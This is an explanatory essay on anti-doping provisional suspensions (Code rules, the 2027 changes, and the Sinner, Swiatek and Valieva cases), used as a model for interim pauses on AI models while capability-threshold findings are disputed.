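# Provisional suspensions in anti-doping as a model for interim measures on AI models

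## What is a provisional suspension, and which AI disputes resemble it?

A provisional suspension temporarily bars an athlete from competition while a doping case against them is undecided. It often follows a positive drug test and can begin months before the athlete gets a hearing. The rules come from the World Anti-Doping Code (the Code), which the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes and which sports federations and national anti-doping agencies adopt. According to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, the aim is for every athlete to have the same procedures and protections, whatever their sport or nationality. The first Code dates from 2003. The 2021 version applies until a revised one takes effect on 1 January 2027.

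AI developers and regulators face a similar problem. An evaluator may conclude that a new AI model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, and the developer may respond that the test was poor. Someone must then decide whether people should keep using the model until the dispute is resolved. Sports bodies have established rules for the equivalent decision, and in some cases they suspend the athlete before the dispute is resolved.

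### One positive test, from sample to appeal

Suppose a runner gives urine after a race, and it contains EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells. The runner then divides the urine between two bottles, the A sample and the B sample. The laboratory tests A first and keeps B to check the result. This safeguard matters because a violation can end an elite career, according to *A Sample and B Sample Rules for Anti-Doping Violations*, a guide by the law firm Global Sports Advocates.

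According to Sport Integrity Australia, an Australian government agency, the laboratory certifies a positive result, enters it in a global database and reports it as an "adverse analytical finding" to the anti-doping organisation that ordered the test. That organisation may be an international federation, a national agency or the organiser of a major event. Occasionally the laboratory reports an "atypical" result, which is neither positive nor negative. The organisation must then investigate, and it usually need not tell the athlete until it has decided whether to treat the result as a positive.

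When a sample tests positive, the organisation checks for innocent explanations before it contacts the runner. WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management*, the detailed rulebook for handling cases, lists what to look for: a medical exemption, an apparent collection or laboratory error that caused the result, or a drug taken by a permitted route, such as an inhaler. If the review finds none of these, the organisation must notify the runner within 21 days of the laboratory's report, though missing the deadline does not void the finding. The notice covers the finding, the right to have the B sample tested and to watch the test, and the chance to offer an explanation.

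For EPO, the same notice imposes the provisional suspension, which starts that day. The organisation can choose whether to impose one for some other substances. So the runner is usually out of competition before anyone has heard their defence.

The lab then tests the B sample if the runner or the organisation wants it tested. WADA recommends doing this within about a month of the A result. The United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) is often quicker, and its *Results Management Resources* gives a typical wait of 10 working days from the athlete's request. If the B sample does not confirm the A result, the suspension for having the drug in the body ends, though the organisation may keep the runner suspended on a different charge if it has other evidence. If the B sample does confirm the A result, or the runner waives the second test, that is enough to prove a violation under WADA's *2027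 World Anti-Doping Code*. Nobody has to show that the runner meant to cheat or was careless, though intent and fault affect the length of the ban.

If the runner's explanation does not satisfy the organisation, it charges the runner, stating the facts it relies on and the penalty it wants. The runner has up to 20 days to respond, and can shorten the ban by a quarter by accepting the violation and the penalty in time. Otherwise the case goes to a hearing panel, whose members must have had no part in the investigation. The panel should normally decide within two months of the hearing. The runner, the federation or WADA may then appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears international doping cases. CAS considers the case afresh and does not have to defer to the first panel.

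WADA's guideline is six months from the notice to the first panel's decision, with allowance for complex cases and for delays outside the organisation's control. An appeal takes additional time. The 2027 rules keep the same order of stages as the 2021 edition of WADA's *International Standard for Results Management*.

### A bar that decides nothing about guilt

If the runner loses, the panel imposes a period of ineligibility, which is the Code's term for a ban. For EPO the starting point is four years. This sanction rests on a finding that the runner broke the rules, whereas a provisional suspension does not. WADA explains in a comment on how to write decisions that a decision on a provisional suspension need not determine whether a violation took place. Lawyers call this kind of temporary order an interim measure.

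Bodies that deal with other kinds of misconduct make the same distinction. The Athletics Integrity Unit, which polices track and field, states in *Provisional Suspensions In Force* (2026) that a suspension in a non-doping case is "not an early determination of guilt". Colucci (2026) quotes a CAS panel that, in an Olympic case about protecting people from abuse, called the suspension "a precautionary and protective measure, and not a disciplinary sanction".

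A provisional suspension and a ban both keep the runner off the track, and time served under the suspension counts towards the ban. But a ban runs for a fixed term, while a provisional suspension lasts until the final decision unless somebody lifts it earlier. In a case that Andrus Veerpalu brought against the international ski federation, CAS used this difference to justify a stricter test for lifting a provisional suspension early. It reasoned that the stricter test makes sense because a panel can overturn the suspension as soon as it is able to reach a decision.

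That argument weakens the longer panels take to decide. On 20 October 2026, the Athletics Integrity Unit listed 17 people under provisional suspension. Six of the entries were more than six months old, and the oldest dated from March 2025, 19 months earlier. A list of open cases exaggerates the typical wait, because quick cases drop off it. Still, some people are provisionally suspended for well over a year, even though the measure is justified on the grounds that it will be short.

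### Why sport does not wait for the hearing

The first reason is to protect the event and its other participants. iNADO, the association of national anti-doping organisations, argues in *Provisional Suspensions to protect the Integrity of Competitions* (2022) that the principle applies regardless of the suspended athlete's age, since "it is not the athlete but the competition that is the target". CAS gave a similar account in the Veerpalu case, describing the rule as protection for participants who are not under suspicion.

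The alternative to a provisional suspension is to let everyone compete and disqualify the cheats later, but this corrects the results and does little else. Sport does this too when an athlete keeps competing after a notice. If the athlete then loses the case, they may forfeit any prizes won in between. The runner who came fourth may get a bronze medal long after the ceremony, but a runner who went out in the heats, one place behind somebody on EPO, never gets to run the final.

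The second reason is trust. In 2022 CAS confirmed the lifting of a Russian figure skater's provisional suspension, which had followed a positive test. WADA objected that letting young athletes compete in such cases could undermine athletes' confidence "that they are competing on a level playing field". This concern applies even if the athlete turns out to be innocent, because rivals and spectators have to judge the result while the positive test is unresolved.

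### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a law, treaty or company policy requires stronger precautions. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the safety policies of twelve companies and found such thresholds in nine. The thresholds most commonly covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic, for example, set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction.

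Under these policies the developer does much of the testing itself, though outside evaluators may take part. It also sets the thresholds, much as if a runner wrote the list of banned drugs and owned the testing laboratory. Regulation still leaves the developer to set the thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

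A threshold finding is an evaluator's or authority's conclusion that a model has crossed one of these lines. Such a finding is more open to dispute than a urine test, because any quantity of most banned substances in a sample is a violation, whereas an AI threshold tends to depend on words like "significantly" or "meaningful".

Some disputes will be about the design of the test. Evaluators may compare a model's written answers on biology with those of experts, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do at a task with the model's help. A developer whose model scores high on the written questions can fairly object that answering them is very different from making anything in a laboratory. Evaluators must also choose what to compare the model with. In the policies that METR collected in December 2025, OpenAI measured help to novices against the tools available in 2021,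 Google DeepMind used a baseline without generative AI, and Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A new model that was only as helpful as its competitors might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's.

Disputes can also arise over how hard the evaluator tried to draw out a model's abilities. Specialists call this work elicitation. A model may fail at a task when simply asked, but succeed with better instructions, extra software tools, many attempts or some further training. Too little elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless, so seven of the twelve policies include an intention not to underestimate what a model can do. If the evaluator does a great deal of it, the developer may reply that no real user would go to such lengths. Both complaints can be reasonable, and nobody can judge between them until the amount of effort is disclosed.

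The last common dispute is over whether safeguards count. Google DeepMind defined its thresholds by the risk a model may pose "absent mitigation measures", so a filter that blocked every dangerous answer would change what the company could do next but not the finding itself. Under OpenAI's similar policy, a model with a "High" level of ability could be released once its safeguards were good enough, while a "Critical" level also called for safeguards during development. A developer who says "our filters stop this" may be accepting the finding and contesting only the consequence, so an authority needs to establish which of the two is in dispute.

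AI disputes have no exact counterpart to the B sample. A second evaluator can rerun the tests on the same model, which would catch mistakes in how they were first run but would not show whether they measured the right thing.

### Which disputes are alike

A temporary order on an AI model could take two forms. A deployment pause would stop some or all use of a finished model, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's model Fable 5 shows that this can happen. A training halt would stop the computing run that is producing or improving a model. Many companies have already accepted similar measures in their written policies. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Those conditions apply when a dangerous ability emerges before adequate protections are ready. They are harder to apply when the developer and the evaluator disagree about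 whether the ability has emerged.

An AI dispute most closely resembles a provisional suspension case when a competent evaluator has reported that a model crossed a danger threshold, the developer contests the report on specific grounds, and a retest or ruling will take weeks or months. A developer that accepts the finding and holds the model back is like an athlete who accepts a ban, so nobody needs an interim measure. A borderline or confusing test score is closer to an anti-doping laboratory's atypical result, and the sensible response is usually more testing.

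Whoever decides what happens in those weeks has evidence that is strong enough to cause concern but too weak to settle the matter. A mistake in either direction can do harm. An innocent runner may miss the only Olympics of their career, and a pause on a harmless model would cost its developer money and take a useful tool away from the people who rely on it. But waiting harms people if the positive test or the threshold finding proves right. The main difference between the two cases is that an athlete's suspension protects a contest, while an AI pause would protect the public, including people who have never used the model.

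## When does a positive test suspend an athlete before any hearing?

A positive test leads to automatic suspension if the drug is a kind that athletes seldom take for an innocent reason. For other drugs, and for violations that involve no test, the anti-doping organisation can usually choose whether to suspend the athlete. Both rules are in Article 7.4 of the Code, and WADA has changed which cases fall under each rule for 2027.

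### How the decision works

Under the 2027 Code, an organisation that has finished its first checks on a case can work through four steps:

1. Does the case rest on a positive test, or on an adverse finding from the athlete's long-term blood or steroid profile? If it rests on something else, such as a refusal to give a sample, suspension is optional.
2. Does WADA class the substance or method as "specified"? If so, suspension is optional.
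3. Does WADA class the substance as a "substance of abuse", meaning a drug that people often misuse outside sport? If so, suspension is optional.
4. If none of these exceptions applies, the organisation must suspend the athlete.

A banned substance counts as specified unless WADA's list of banned substances and methods marks it as non-specified, as it does for substances such as anabolic steroids and EPO. Banned methods, such as blood transfusions, are non-specified unless the list says otherwise.

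After a positive test, the suspension starts when the organisation notifies the athlete. It starts later if the evidence comes from the athlete biological passport, a record of markers in an athlete's blood or urine over time. An unusual change in these markers can point to doping even when no laboratory has found a drug. According to WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, a summary of changes to the case-handling rules, one expert reviews the passport first, followed by a panel of three. The case stops unless all three agree that doping is likely. The experts also consider any explanation the athlete offers. Suspension becomes compulsory only when this review is over and the organisation sends a formal charge, although the organisation may impose an optional suspension sooner.

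An athlete with a suspicious profile can answer the experts before an automatic suspension, but an athlete who tests positive for EPO cannot. This is probably because a profile does not identify a drug, so experts have to infer doping from a pattern. Specialists also have to infer a threshold finding about an AI model from several results, so the profile procedure is a closer analogy for it than the urine test.

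### Where the organisation has a choice

An organisation first decides whether its rules will allow optional suspensions, and then whether to impose one in a particular case. In New Zealand, the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 7* provides for both mandatory and optional suspensions. The commission "shall" suspend in mandatory cases and "may" suspend in optional ones.

Suspension before a hearing is optional for specified substances, missed tests, tampering with a sample, possession, trafficking and helping someone else to dope, so it can apply to coaches and doctors as well as athletes. Some of these cases are more serious than any single positive test. The organisation may let a coach who supplies steroids to a whole squad keep working until the hearing, while an athlete who tests positive for one of those steroids may not compete. But trafficking cases rely on messages, witnesses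 and seized packages, and their strength varies a great deal, so it makes sense for someone to look at the evidence before suspending anyone.

Article 7.4.2 sets no criteria for using this power. Two organisations could receive the same result for the same stimulant, and one could suspend its athlete while the other let its athlete race.

### Why the category counts for more than the evidence

Specified substances are those that athletes are more likely to have taken for a reason other than improving performance, such as marijuana and the stimulants in cold medicines, which are WADA's examples. WADA states in the Code that they "should not in any way be considered less important or less dangerous" than non-specified substances.

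WADA therefore makes one judgement about a whole class of drugs, and organisations apply it to everybody who tests positive for one of them. The amount in the sample, a clean record and a plausible explanation make no difference at this stage. Athletes also cannot challenge the drug's classification, because the Code makes it final.

The same classification affects the eventual ban. For a non-specified substance, the starting point is four years, and the athlete must prove the violation was unintentional to reduce it to two. For a specified substance, the starting point is two years, and the organisation must prove intent to raise it to four. Automatic suspension thus falls mainly on athletes who face the longest bans, so a suspension of a few months is less likely to outlast the eventual ban.

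The quality of the evidence matters when the laboratory decides what to report and when the organisation makes its first checks. Once a positive result has passed those checks, the organisation must treat doubtful and clear cases the same way.

### What changes in 2027

The table compares the triggers in the 2027 Code with those in WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021*.

| Basis of the case | 2021 Code | 2027 Code |
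|---|---|---|
| Positive test, non-specified substance | Mandatory, "promptly upon or after" the review and notice | Mandatory, on sending the notice |
| Adverse profile finding | Mandatory after expert review | Mandatory after expert review, on sending the charge |
| Positive test, specified substance | Optional | Optional |
| Positive test, non-specified substance of abuse, such as cocaine | Mandatory | Optional |
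| Violation without a positive test | Optional | Optional |
| Competing while banned or suspended | Not listed in Article 7.4 | Optional |

The words "upon or after" allowed an organisation to notify an athlete first and suspend them some days later. From 2027, the two steps happen together. WADA links this change to a report by Eric Cottier, an independent prosecutor who investigated 28 positive tests for trimetazidine, a heart medicine, involving 23 Chinese swimmers.

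WADA took substances of abuse out of the mandatory branch because short bans made provisional suspensions hard to apply. Under the 2021 Code, an athlete who qualified for the reduced penalty was banned for three months, or one month if they completed a treatment programme. According to the summary of the first draft in WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, organisations reported difficulty in handling a case and imposing a provisional suspension when the ban might last only a month. An athlete could easily be suspended for longer than the ban while waiting for a decision.

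Provisional suspension changes from mandatory to optional for only some recreational drugs. *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that the change applies to substances of abuse that are not also specified substances, such as cocaine. Cannabis is specified, so suspension for it was already optional.

An athlete who tests positive for a non-specified drug is suspended automatically even if the drug came from a tainted supplement, and has to raise the contamination afterwards as a reason for ending the suspension. The heading of the optional rule in the 2021 Code might suggest otherwise because it mentions "Contaminated Products", and WADA dropped those words from the 2027 heading. The 2027 Code also replaces the 2021 guarantee of a provisional or expedited hearing with a new procedure for applying to have a suspension lifted.

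### Three cases

Suppose first that a weightlifter's sample contains an anabolic steroid. The drug is non-specified and not a substance of abuse, so suspension is mandatory under both Codes. Under the 2027 Code, the weightlifter receives the notice and the suspension together. They would miss a competition starting the next morning, even if they had no time to find out where the steroid came from.

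Suppose a cyclist takes a cold remedy before a race and tests positive for a specified stimulant. Both Codes make suspension optional. The organisation may suspend the cyclist at once if its rules allow it, or let them race while the case continues. A cyclist who keeps racing may lose those results later, and could avoid that risk by accepting a suspension voluntarily.

The third athlete is a runner who takes cocaine at a party on Thursday and races on Saturday. Cocaine is banned only in competition, a period that begins at 11:59 p.m. on the day before the event, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited List*. Taking the drug on Thursday does not break the rules by itself, but the runner commits a violation if the laboratory finds it in a sample from Saturday's race.

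Under the 2021 Code, the runner faces mandatory suspension because cocaine is a non-specified substance. They can ask a panel to lift the suspension by showing that they qualify for the reduced ban for substances of abuse. Under the 2027 Code, the organisation may let the runner keep competing from the start. The only difference between the two cases is that WADA has moved cocaine into the category for which suspension is optional.

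### Accepting a suspension voluntarily

An athlete who has not been suspended can still choose to stop competing, usually because they expect to lose and want the ban to end sooner. Article 7.4.4, which is worded almost identically in both Codes, sets the deadline for doing so. After a positive test, the athlete has until the later of two dates to accept a suspension: ten days after the B sample report (or after waiving the B test), or the day they first compete after that report. In cases without a positive test, the notice of the violation replaces the B sample report. Coaches and other support staff have ten days from the notice, with no extension.

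If the cyclist with the cold remedy receives the B sample report on 1 March, the ten days end on 11 March. But if their next race is on 20 April, they have until then to decide whether to accept a suspension. If they accept on 20 April and a panel imposes a two-year ban on 20 October, the six months already served count towards the ban, which leaves 18 months. If they had stopped racing without accepting a suspension, they would get no credit, even if their team had refused to let them ride. The acceptance must be in writing, and WADA adds that nobody may treat it as an admission of guilt.

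The cyclist can end the voluntary suspension at any time but forfeits all the credit by doing so. If they return in September for one important race, the five months they have missed no longer count, and a panel could still impose the full two years. This prevents athletes from collecting credit during the quiet part of a season and then returning for the championships.

### What a suspended athlete may not do

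The 2027 Code bars a suspended person from taking part "in any capacity" in activities that a sports body or one of its member clubs authorises or organises, apart from anti-doping education and rehabilitation. WADA counts training and administrative work as activities, along with social functions where the person has an official role. A suspended athlete may not train with the national team, coach other athletes who are bound by the Code or sit on a federation's board. The suspension also covers professional leagues, as well as competitions and training that a government agency funds.

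WADA illustrates the limits with examples about athletes serving bans, who fall under the same article. A distance runner can run with friends, even if they are elite athletes. A swimmer can use the pool where the national team trains if they stay in a separate lane and take no part in the team's session. An individual sponsor can keep paying a gymnast if the payments have no connection with a sports body. Clubs generally may not pay a suspended person for sporting work, but a club that employs an athlete under contract may keep paying their wages.

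A provisional suspension is stricter than a ban in one respect. A banned athlete may rejoin team training for the last two months of the ban or its last quarter, whichever is shorter. A provisional suspension has no similar allowance, and no fixed end from which to count back. This matters most in team sports and in sports such as gymnastics and ski jumping, where athletes cannot prepare properly on their own.

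The suspension also applies in every sport and country covered by the Code. If a national agency suspends a cyclist, the cyclist cannot switch to rowing or enter a race abroad. Other sports bodies must enforce the suspension as soon as they are notified or the decision appears in WADA's database. They do not make their own decision, so an athlete who disputes the suspension has to challenge the agency that imposed it. An athlete who competes anyway loses the results and all credit for the time already served.

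Under the 2027 Code, a suspension imposed by the organiser of a major event, such as the Olympics, continues after the event if it is still in place when the event closes. The athlete can ask a panel under the international federation's rules to lift it.

### Should suspension be automatic?

The obvious argument for suspending an athlete before any hearing is speed. An organisation can send a standard letter within hours of completing its checks, whereas a decision on the merits requires evidence and argument from both sides. An athlete with a final on Sunday would have a strong reason to ask for more time.

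The second argument is equal treatment. WADA defends uniform bans by arguing that two athletes from the same country who test positive for the same drug in similar circumstances should not receive different penalties merely because they play different sports. The same reasoning applies to the months before a hearing, although WADA has not applied it throughout, since it leaves some provisional suspensions optional. Uniformity also creates unfairness, as WADA acknowledges when it discusses bans, because a year away does much more harm to an athlete in a sport where careers are short.

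An automatic rule also protects organisations from outside pressure and from their own loyalties. A national agency may have to decide whether the country's best medal prospect can compete next week, and a federation may depend on a star to sell tickets. If they can choose whether to suspend, they will face demands to let the athlete compete. Rivals have little protection against favouritism, because the Code gives no right of appeal to athletes who would benefit from another competitor's disqualification. WADA can appeal against a failure to suspend, but the event may be over before CAS rules.

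The main objection is that the rule treats very different cases alike. Under the 2027 Code, contamination can come from food, drink, the environment or contact with another person. A rower who absorbs a trace of a steroid in one of these ways is suspended just like one who injected it. But the organisation cannot safely exempt small amounts, because a trace may also be left over from a large dose taken weeks earlier. Telling the two apart may require further tests, expert evidence and a search for the source, and the suspension begins before this work is finished.

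Under the 2027 Code, the rule applies even when the organisation believes the athletes. Suppose ten rowers eat in the same canteen and test positive for the same non-specified drug, and their national agency concludes that the food was probably to blame. Before it can close the cases, the agency must send the notices, impose the mandatory suspensions and ask an independent expert whether there are compelling reasons to depart from the normal process. This guards against an agency inventing a contamination story to protect its own team, but it also means that ten people who probably did nothing wrong are suspended, at least until they can get the suspensions lifted.

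WADA accepted part of this criticism when it made suspension optional for cocaine, because a long provisional suspension is hard to justify when the ban itself is short. But the same problem can arise with steroids, since an athlete who proves contamination may receive only a reprimand or no penalty, yet is automatically suspended at the outset, like someone facing a four-year ban. The automatic rule is much easier to defend if an innocent athlete can get out of a suspension quickly.

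## How does an athlete get a provisional suspension lifted?

An athlete can apply to have a provisional suspension lifted as soon as it starts, and one tennis player was free to compete again the next day. Under the 2027 Code, the athlete normally has to show that the case is likely to end without a ban. Having a clean record or an important race coming up does not help. Some panels have also considered how much harm a mistaken suspension would do, which can change the outcome. In 2022, this helped a 15-year-old figure skater to compete at the Winter Olympics after a positive test.

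### The four grounds in the 2027 Code

Under Article 7.4.1, any one of these grounds is enough to lift a mandatory suspension:

- The case is likely to end in a finding that the athlete committed no violation.
- The case is likely to end in a finding of "no fault or negligence", which means that the athlete could not have known about the drug even with the greatest care. The violation stands, but there is no ban.
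- The case is likely to end in a reprimand without a ban because the drug came from a contaminated source.
- The athlete has already spent longer under suspension than the ban the organisation is asking for in its charge.

An athlete can use the ground about time served only once her suspension has lasted as long as the ban the organisation seeks, even if a panel would probably impose a shorter one. Suppose a swimmer's suspension starts in March. In June the organisation charges her and asks for a two-year ban, while her lawyer expects a panel to give her four months. By August she has served more than four months, but she cannot use this ground until she has served two years. No athlete can use it before the organisation sends a charge.

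The list does not include hardship or a long delay as grounds, and it has no separate rule for children. It covers only mandatory suspensions. For optional ones, Article 7.4 sets out how to apply but gives no grounds, so the athlete has to look for them in the organisation's own rules.

### How strong the evidence must be

In a comment on Article 7.4.1, WADA defines "likely" as "a well-founded assertion". It gives no percentage, but the standard is well above a mere possibility or a plausible story and somewhat below the balance of probability, which means more likely than not. An athlete could therefore succeed with a case that is slightly more likely to fail than to win. The athlete also needs concrete evidence.

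Suppose a weightlifter blames a positive steroid test on a protein powder. This is plausible because supplements are sometimes contaminated, but it would not be enough on its own. If she has a receipt and a laboratory has found the steroid in her tub, she has concrete evidence. The organisation may still suspect that she added the steroid after the positive test. Finding it in a sealed tub from the same batch would help to address that suspicion.

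The standard is higher at the final hearing, where an athlete who pleads no fault must normally prove on the balance of probability how the drug got into their body. On much the same evidence, a panel could therefore be right to lift a suspension and right to impose a ban later.

In practice the athlete bears the burden of proof. The positive test is already strong evidence of a violation, so the athlete has to give the organisation a reason to expect a lenient result. The 2021 Code requires that "the Athlete demonstrates" the ground to a hearing panel, but the 2027 text does not specify who must do so. An organisation that finds evidence in the athlete's favour can presumably rely on it. When a suspension from a major event continues after the event, the international federation's panel may also reconsider it without waiting for an application.

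### From the application to a CAS arbitrator

The 2027 Code requires an athlete to apply to the anti-doping organisation before going to CAS. Each organisation's rules must either have it decide applications alone or let an athlete it rejects apply again to a hearing panel. The athlete may skip the panel and appeal straight to CAS. If an organisation has no power to lift suspensions, the athlete applies to a hearing panel from the start.

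Sport Resolutions, the dispute service that administers tennis's anti-doping tribunal, gives the reasons for this order in *WADA shares final drafts of the 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*. Athletes can challenge a suspension quickly and in their own language, and an organisation that accepts their arguments can lift it before anyone has to appeal to CAS.

The organisation may be reviewing its own decision, which is the weakness of this process. If it chooses to decide applications alone, the first independent person to consider the athlete's argument will be a CAS arbitrator. The organisation must decide "promptly", but Article 7.4 sets no deadline in days, which could be a serious problem for an athlete with a race next week.

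A single CAS arbitrator hears the appeal. CAS cannot admit it unless the athlete notifies WADA, which may ask to take part. WADA and others entitled to challenge a decision to lift a suspension can go directly to CAS without using the organisation's panel. Neither side can use the appeal to justify delaying the main case, so the athlete may have to prepare a defence to the charge while arguing about the suspension.

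### What the 2021 Code offers instead

WADA's marked-up comparison of the texts shows that the 2021 Code allows a mandatory suspension to be lifted only if the violation is likely to have involved a contaminated product, or if the athlete used a substance of abuse and qualifies for the reduced ban. An athlete whose contamination argument fails cannot appeal the refusal to lift the suspension. From 2027, athletes can appeal a refusal whichever ground they relied on.

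The older rule is easier to satisfy in one respect, because an athlete only has to show that a contaminated product was the likely cause, even if a ban will probably follow. Under the 2027 Code, the athlete must also show that the case is likely to end without a ban. So someone who carelessly bought an untested supplement might prove contamination and still remain suspended.

The 2021 Code also requires organisations to offer either a provisional hearing or an expedited hearing. A provisional hearing is brief and preliminary, in writing or in person, and takes place before the suspension starts or soon afterwards. An expedited hearing decides the whole case on a faster timetable. In 2027, the application to lift the suspension replaces both. It should be quicker when the facts are simple, but an athlete whose case depends on being believed may lose an early chance to speak to a panel.

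### Jannik Sinner: back the next day

Jannik Sinner, an Italian tennis player who became world number two in spring 2024, tested positive twice that March for traces of clostebol, an anabolic steroid. The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), which runs anti-doping in professional tennis, had to suspend him after each result. The Independent Tribunal (2024) that later heard his case described what happened after the suspensions.

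ITIA told Sinner about the first result on 4 April and suspended him that day. He filed an urgent application within hours. Mark Hovell, an independent chair, considered it on paper and lifted the suspension on 5 April. ITIA suspended him again on 17 April over the second sample. Sinner applied the same day, and Hovell lifted that suspension on 20 April. Another paragraph of the tribunal's decision dates the second ruling to 24 April, but WADA later credited Sinner with four days under suspension, which fits the earlier date.

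Sinner could explain the result quickly because the source was inside his own team. His fitness coach had bought a spray for cuts that contains clostebol and is sold without prescription in Italy. His physiotherapist used the spray on his own cut finger for nine days while massaging Sinner with bare hands. The drug could have entered Sinner's body through small sores on his feet and back caused by a skin condition.

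ITIA did not contest this evidence. Hovell also had a statement from the laboratory and, for the second application, a research article it supplied. He concluded that a finding of no fault would probably eliminate any ban. Much of the investigation came later, when ITIA's investigators held ten interviews with Sinner and his team, and three scientists all found the explanation plausible.

It is not entirely clear which standard of proof Hovell applied. Sport Resolutions' *International Tennis Integrity Agency v Jannik Sinner* records that he was "comfortably satisfied" on the balance of probabilities, but comfortable satisfaction is normally a stricter standard than the balance of probabilities, and one that an organisation must meet to prove a violation. Under either standard, Sinner had to prove his case to a higher level than an athlete would under the 2027 definition of "likely".

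The 2021 Code's two grounds might not have covered him. The spray's label listed clostebol, so the spray was not a contaminated product, and clostebol is not a substance of abuse. Hovell could lift the suspensions because tennis's own rules allowed this when a finding of no fault was likely. The 2027 Code extends that ground to athletes in every sport.

The tribunal agreed in August that Sinner bore no fault. WADA appealed to CAS, then settled with Sinner in February 2025 on a three-month ban. According to ITIA, only an agreement could have produced that outcome. Hovell's prediction that there would be no ban was wrong, although ITIA still considered the violation unintentional. Lifting the suspensions still looks right. If the first one had stayed in place until the settlement, Sinner would have been out for more than ten months over a violation that led to a three-month ban.

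### Iga Swiatek: two weeks to find the source

Iga Swiatek, the Polish player who was then world number one, had a harder task because she did not know where the drug had come from. Her sample of 12 August 2024 contained a tiny amount of trimetazidine, the heart medicine involved in the Chinese swimmers' cases. ITIA's *Decision of the International Tennis Integrity Agency* (2024) gives the dates:

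| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 September | ITIA notifies Swiatek and suspends her. |
| 19 September | The laboratory confirms the result in the B sample. |
| 22 September | She applies to lift the suspension and suggests contamination, but cannot name a source. |
| 25 September | ITIA replies that she has not met any of the grounds. |
| 26 September | She names a melatonin medicine that she took for sleep, after experts she hired found trimetazidine in it. |
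| 30 September | ITIA asks for an independent test before it will agree to lift the suspension. |
| 3 October | The tribunal chair postpones his decision until after 9 October, when he expects the results. |
| 4 October | The independent laboratory finds the drug in her opened container and in a sealed one. The chair lifts the suspension that evening. |

The suspension lasted 22 days. She could name the source after 14, and checking it took the other 8. The independent laboratory, in Salt Lake City, tested tablets from a sealed container of the same batch. It found the highest concentrations inside the crushed tablets, which suggested the contamination had happened during manufacture. The amounts were also consistent with the trace in her urine.

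Swiatek missed tournaments in Seoul and Beijing and the entry deadline for another in Wuhan. ITIA explained that because she challenged the suspension within ten days and won, tennis's rules kept it private until the final decision. In November she accepted a one-month ban. The 22 days she had already served counted towards it, so she had eight left, and the ban ended on 4 December. WADA decided in January not to appeal, and Swiatek said she was glad to "get closure", according to RNZ (2025).

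Under the 2027 Code, her first laboratory results might have counted as a "well-founded assertion" on 26 September, eight days before the chair lifted the suspension. But she would also have had to show that a ban was unlikely, and she later received one. Her lawyers could have pointed to earlier American cases involving contaminated medicines, in which the athletes received lighter penalties than hers. The outcome would have been much less certain than under the tennis rule, which required only that a contaminated product was the likely cause.

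### Does fast relief depend on money?

Money helps most when the athlete does not know where the banned drug came from. Swiatek's team had to identify the products she had used, find laboratories to test them and explain the chemistry. Laboratories in Paris and Strasbourg both found the drug in her tablets. She also had hair tests and an expert's evidence that she could not have taken a normal medical dose. Her lawyers had a courier take the containers to Salt Lake City for testing. Each side paid its own costs in the final settlement.

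Sinner's first application needed less scientific evidence. A clear account from his team and a statement from the laboratory, which had no connection with him, were enough. He still needed someone who could prepare a legal application within hours, and it helped that his fitness coach was a qualified pharmacist. A player who travels without a team wouldn't be contaminated by a physiotherapist, but may have neither kind of help if they test positive for another reason.

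Getting a suspension lifted also depends partly on luck. Swiatek still had some of the tablets, and someone was able to find a sealed container from the same batch. The ITIA had tried to buy one and failed, and the manufacturer did not answer its calls or emails. An athlete who had finished the bottle and thrown it away might have given the same explanation and stayed suspended.

The cases of Sinner and Swiatek show what evidence a successful applicant had to produce, and Swiatek's was expensive. ITIA reduced that burden by arranging an urgent independent test, but only after she had found the likely source. Both were among the best-paid players in tennis, so their cases don't show how a player ranked 300th would have fared. The 2027 procedure should cut legal costs for athletes whose organisation agrees with them, because they can avoid CAS, but it will not pay for testing any athlete's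 supplements.

Money helps an athlete less when the dispute is not about the source of a drug. The Russian skier Alexander Legkov appealed his suspension to CAS and mostly lost, because the accusation against him had nothing to do with contamination. He and four team-mates had already asked CAS for urgent relief. According to Infobae's *CAS Rejects the Urgent Requests for Provisional Measures* (2017), CAS refused on 21 February 2017, the day before the world championships opened in Finland.

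### Kamila Valieva: a positive test in the middle of the Olympics

The Russian skater Kamila Valieva gave a urine sample at her national championships on 25 December 2021. A laboratory in Stockholm took more than six weeks to report that the sample contained trimetazidine. By then she had competed in the team event at the Beijing Winter Olympics, and the Russian team had won it. The Russian anti-doping agency, RUSADA, suspended her on 8 February 2022. Its disciplinary committee lifted the suspension the next day because it thought a contaminated product was the likely cause.

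The International Olympic Committee (IOC), WADA and the International Skating Union (ISU) all appealed. CAS heard the three cases together, as OG 22/08 to 22/10, and on 14 February it refused to restore the suspension. Valieva skated in the women's event the following day.

One of the panel's three main reasons was her age. At 15 she was a "protected person", and the 2021 Code allows lighter penalties and different standards of proof for such athletes. The Code does not mention provisional suspensions for them, and the panel treated this as a gap it could fill. David Pavot, a law professor at the University of Sherbrooke, has examined whether the gap was real.

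The panel's argument makes some sense. At a final hearing, a protected person can get a reduced penalty without proving where the drug came from, so it would be odd to demand more proof from the same child just to end a temporary suspension. But WADA replied that the Code "does not allow for specific exceptions" to mandatory suspensions for minors. WADA's reading is more natural, because it had written special rules for minors into other parts of the Code and could have written one here. The 2027 version of Article 7.4 still has no special rule for minors.

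The panel also relied on the late notification. Valieva had only a few days, in the middle of the Games, to find evidence that she could have looked for in January, and the delay was not her fault. This was the strongest of the three reasons, because athletes who are required to prove something should have a fair chance to do it.

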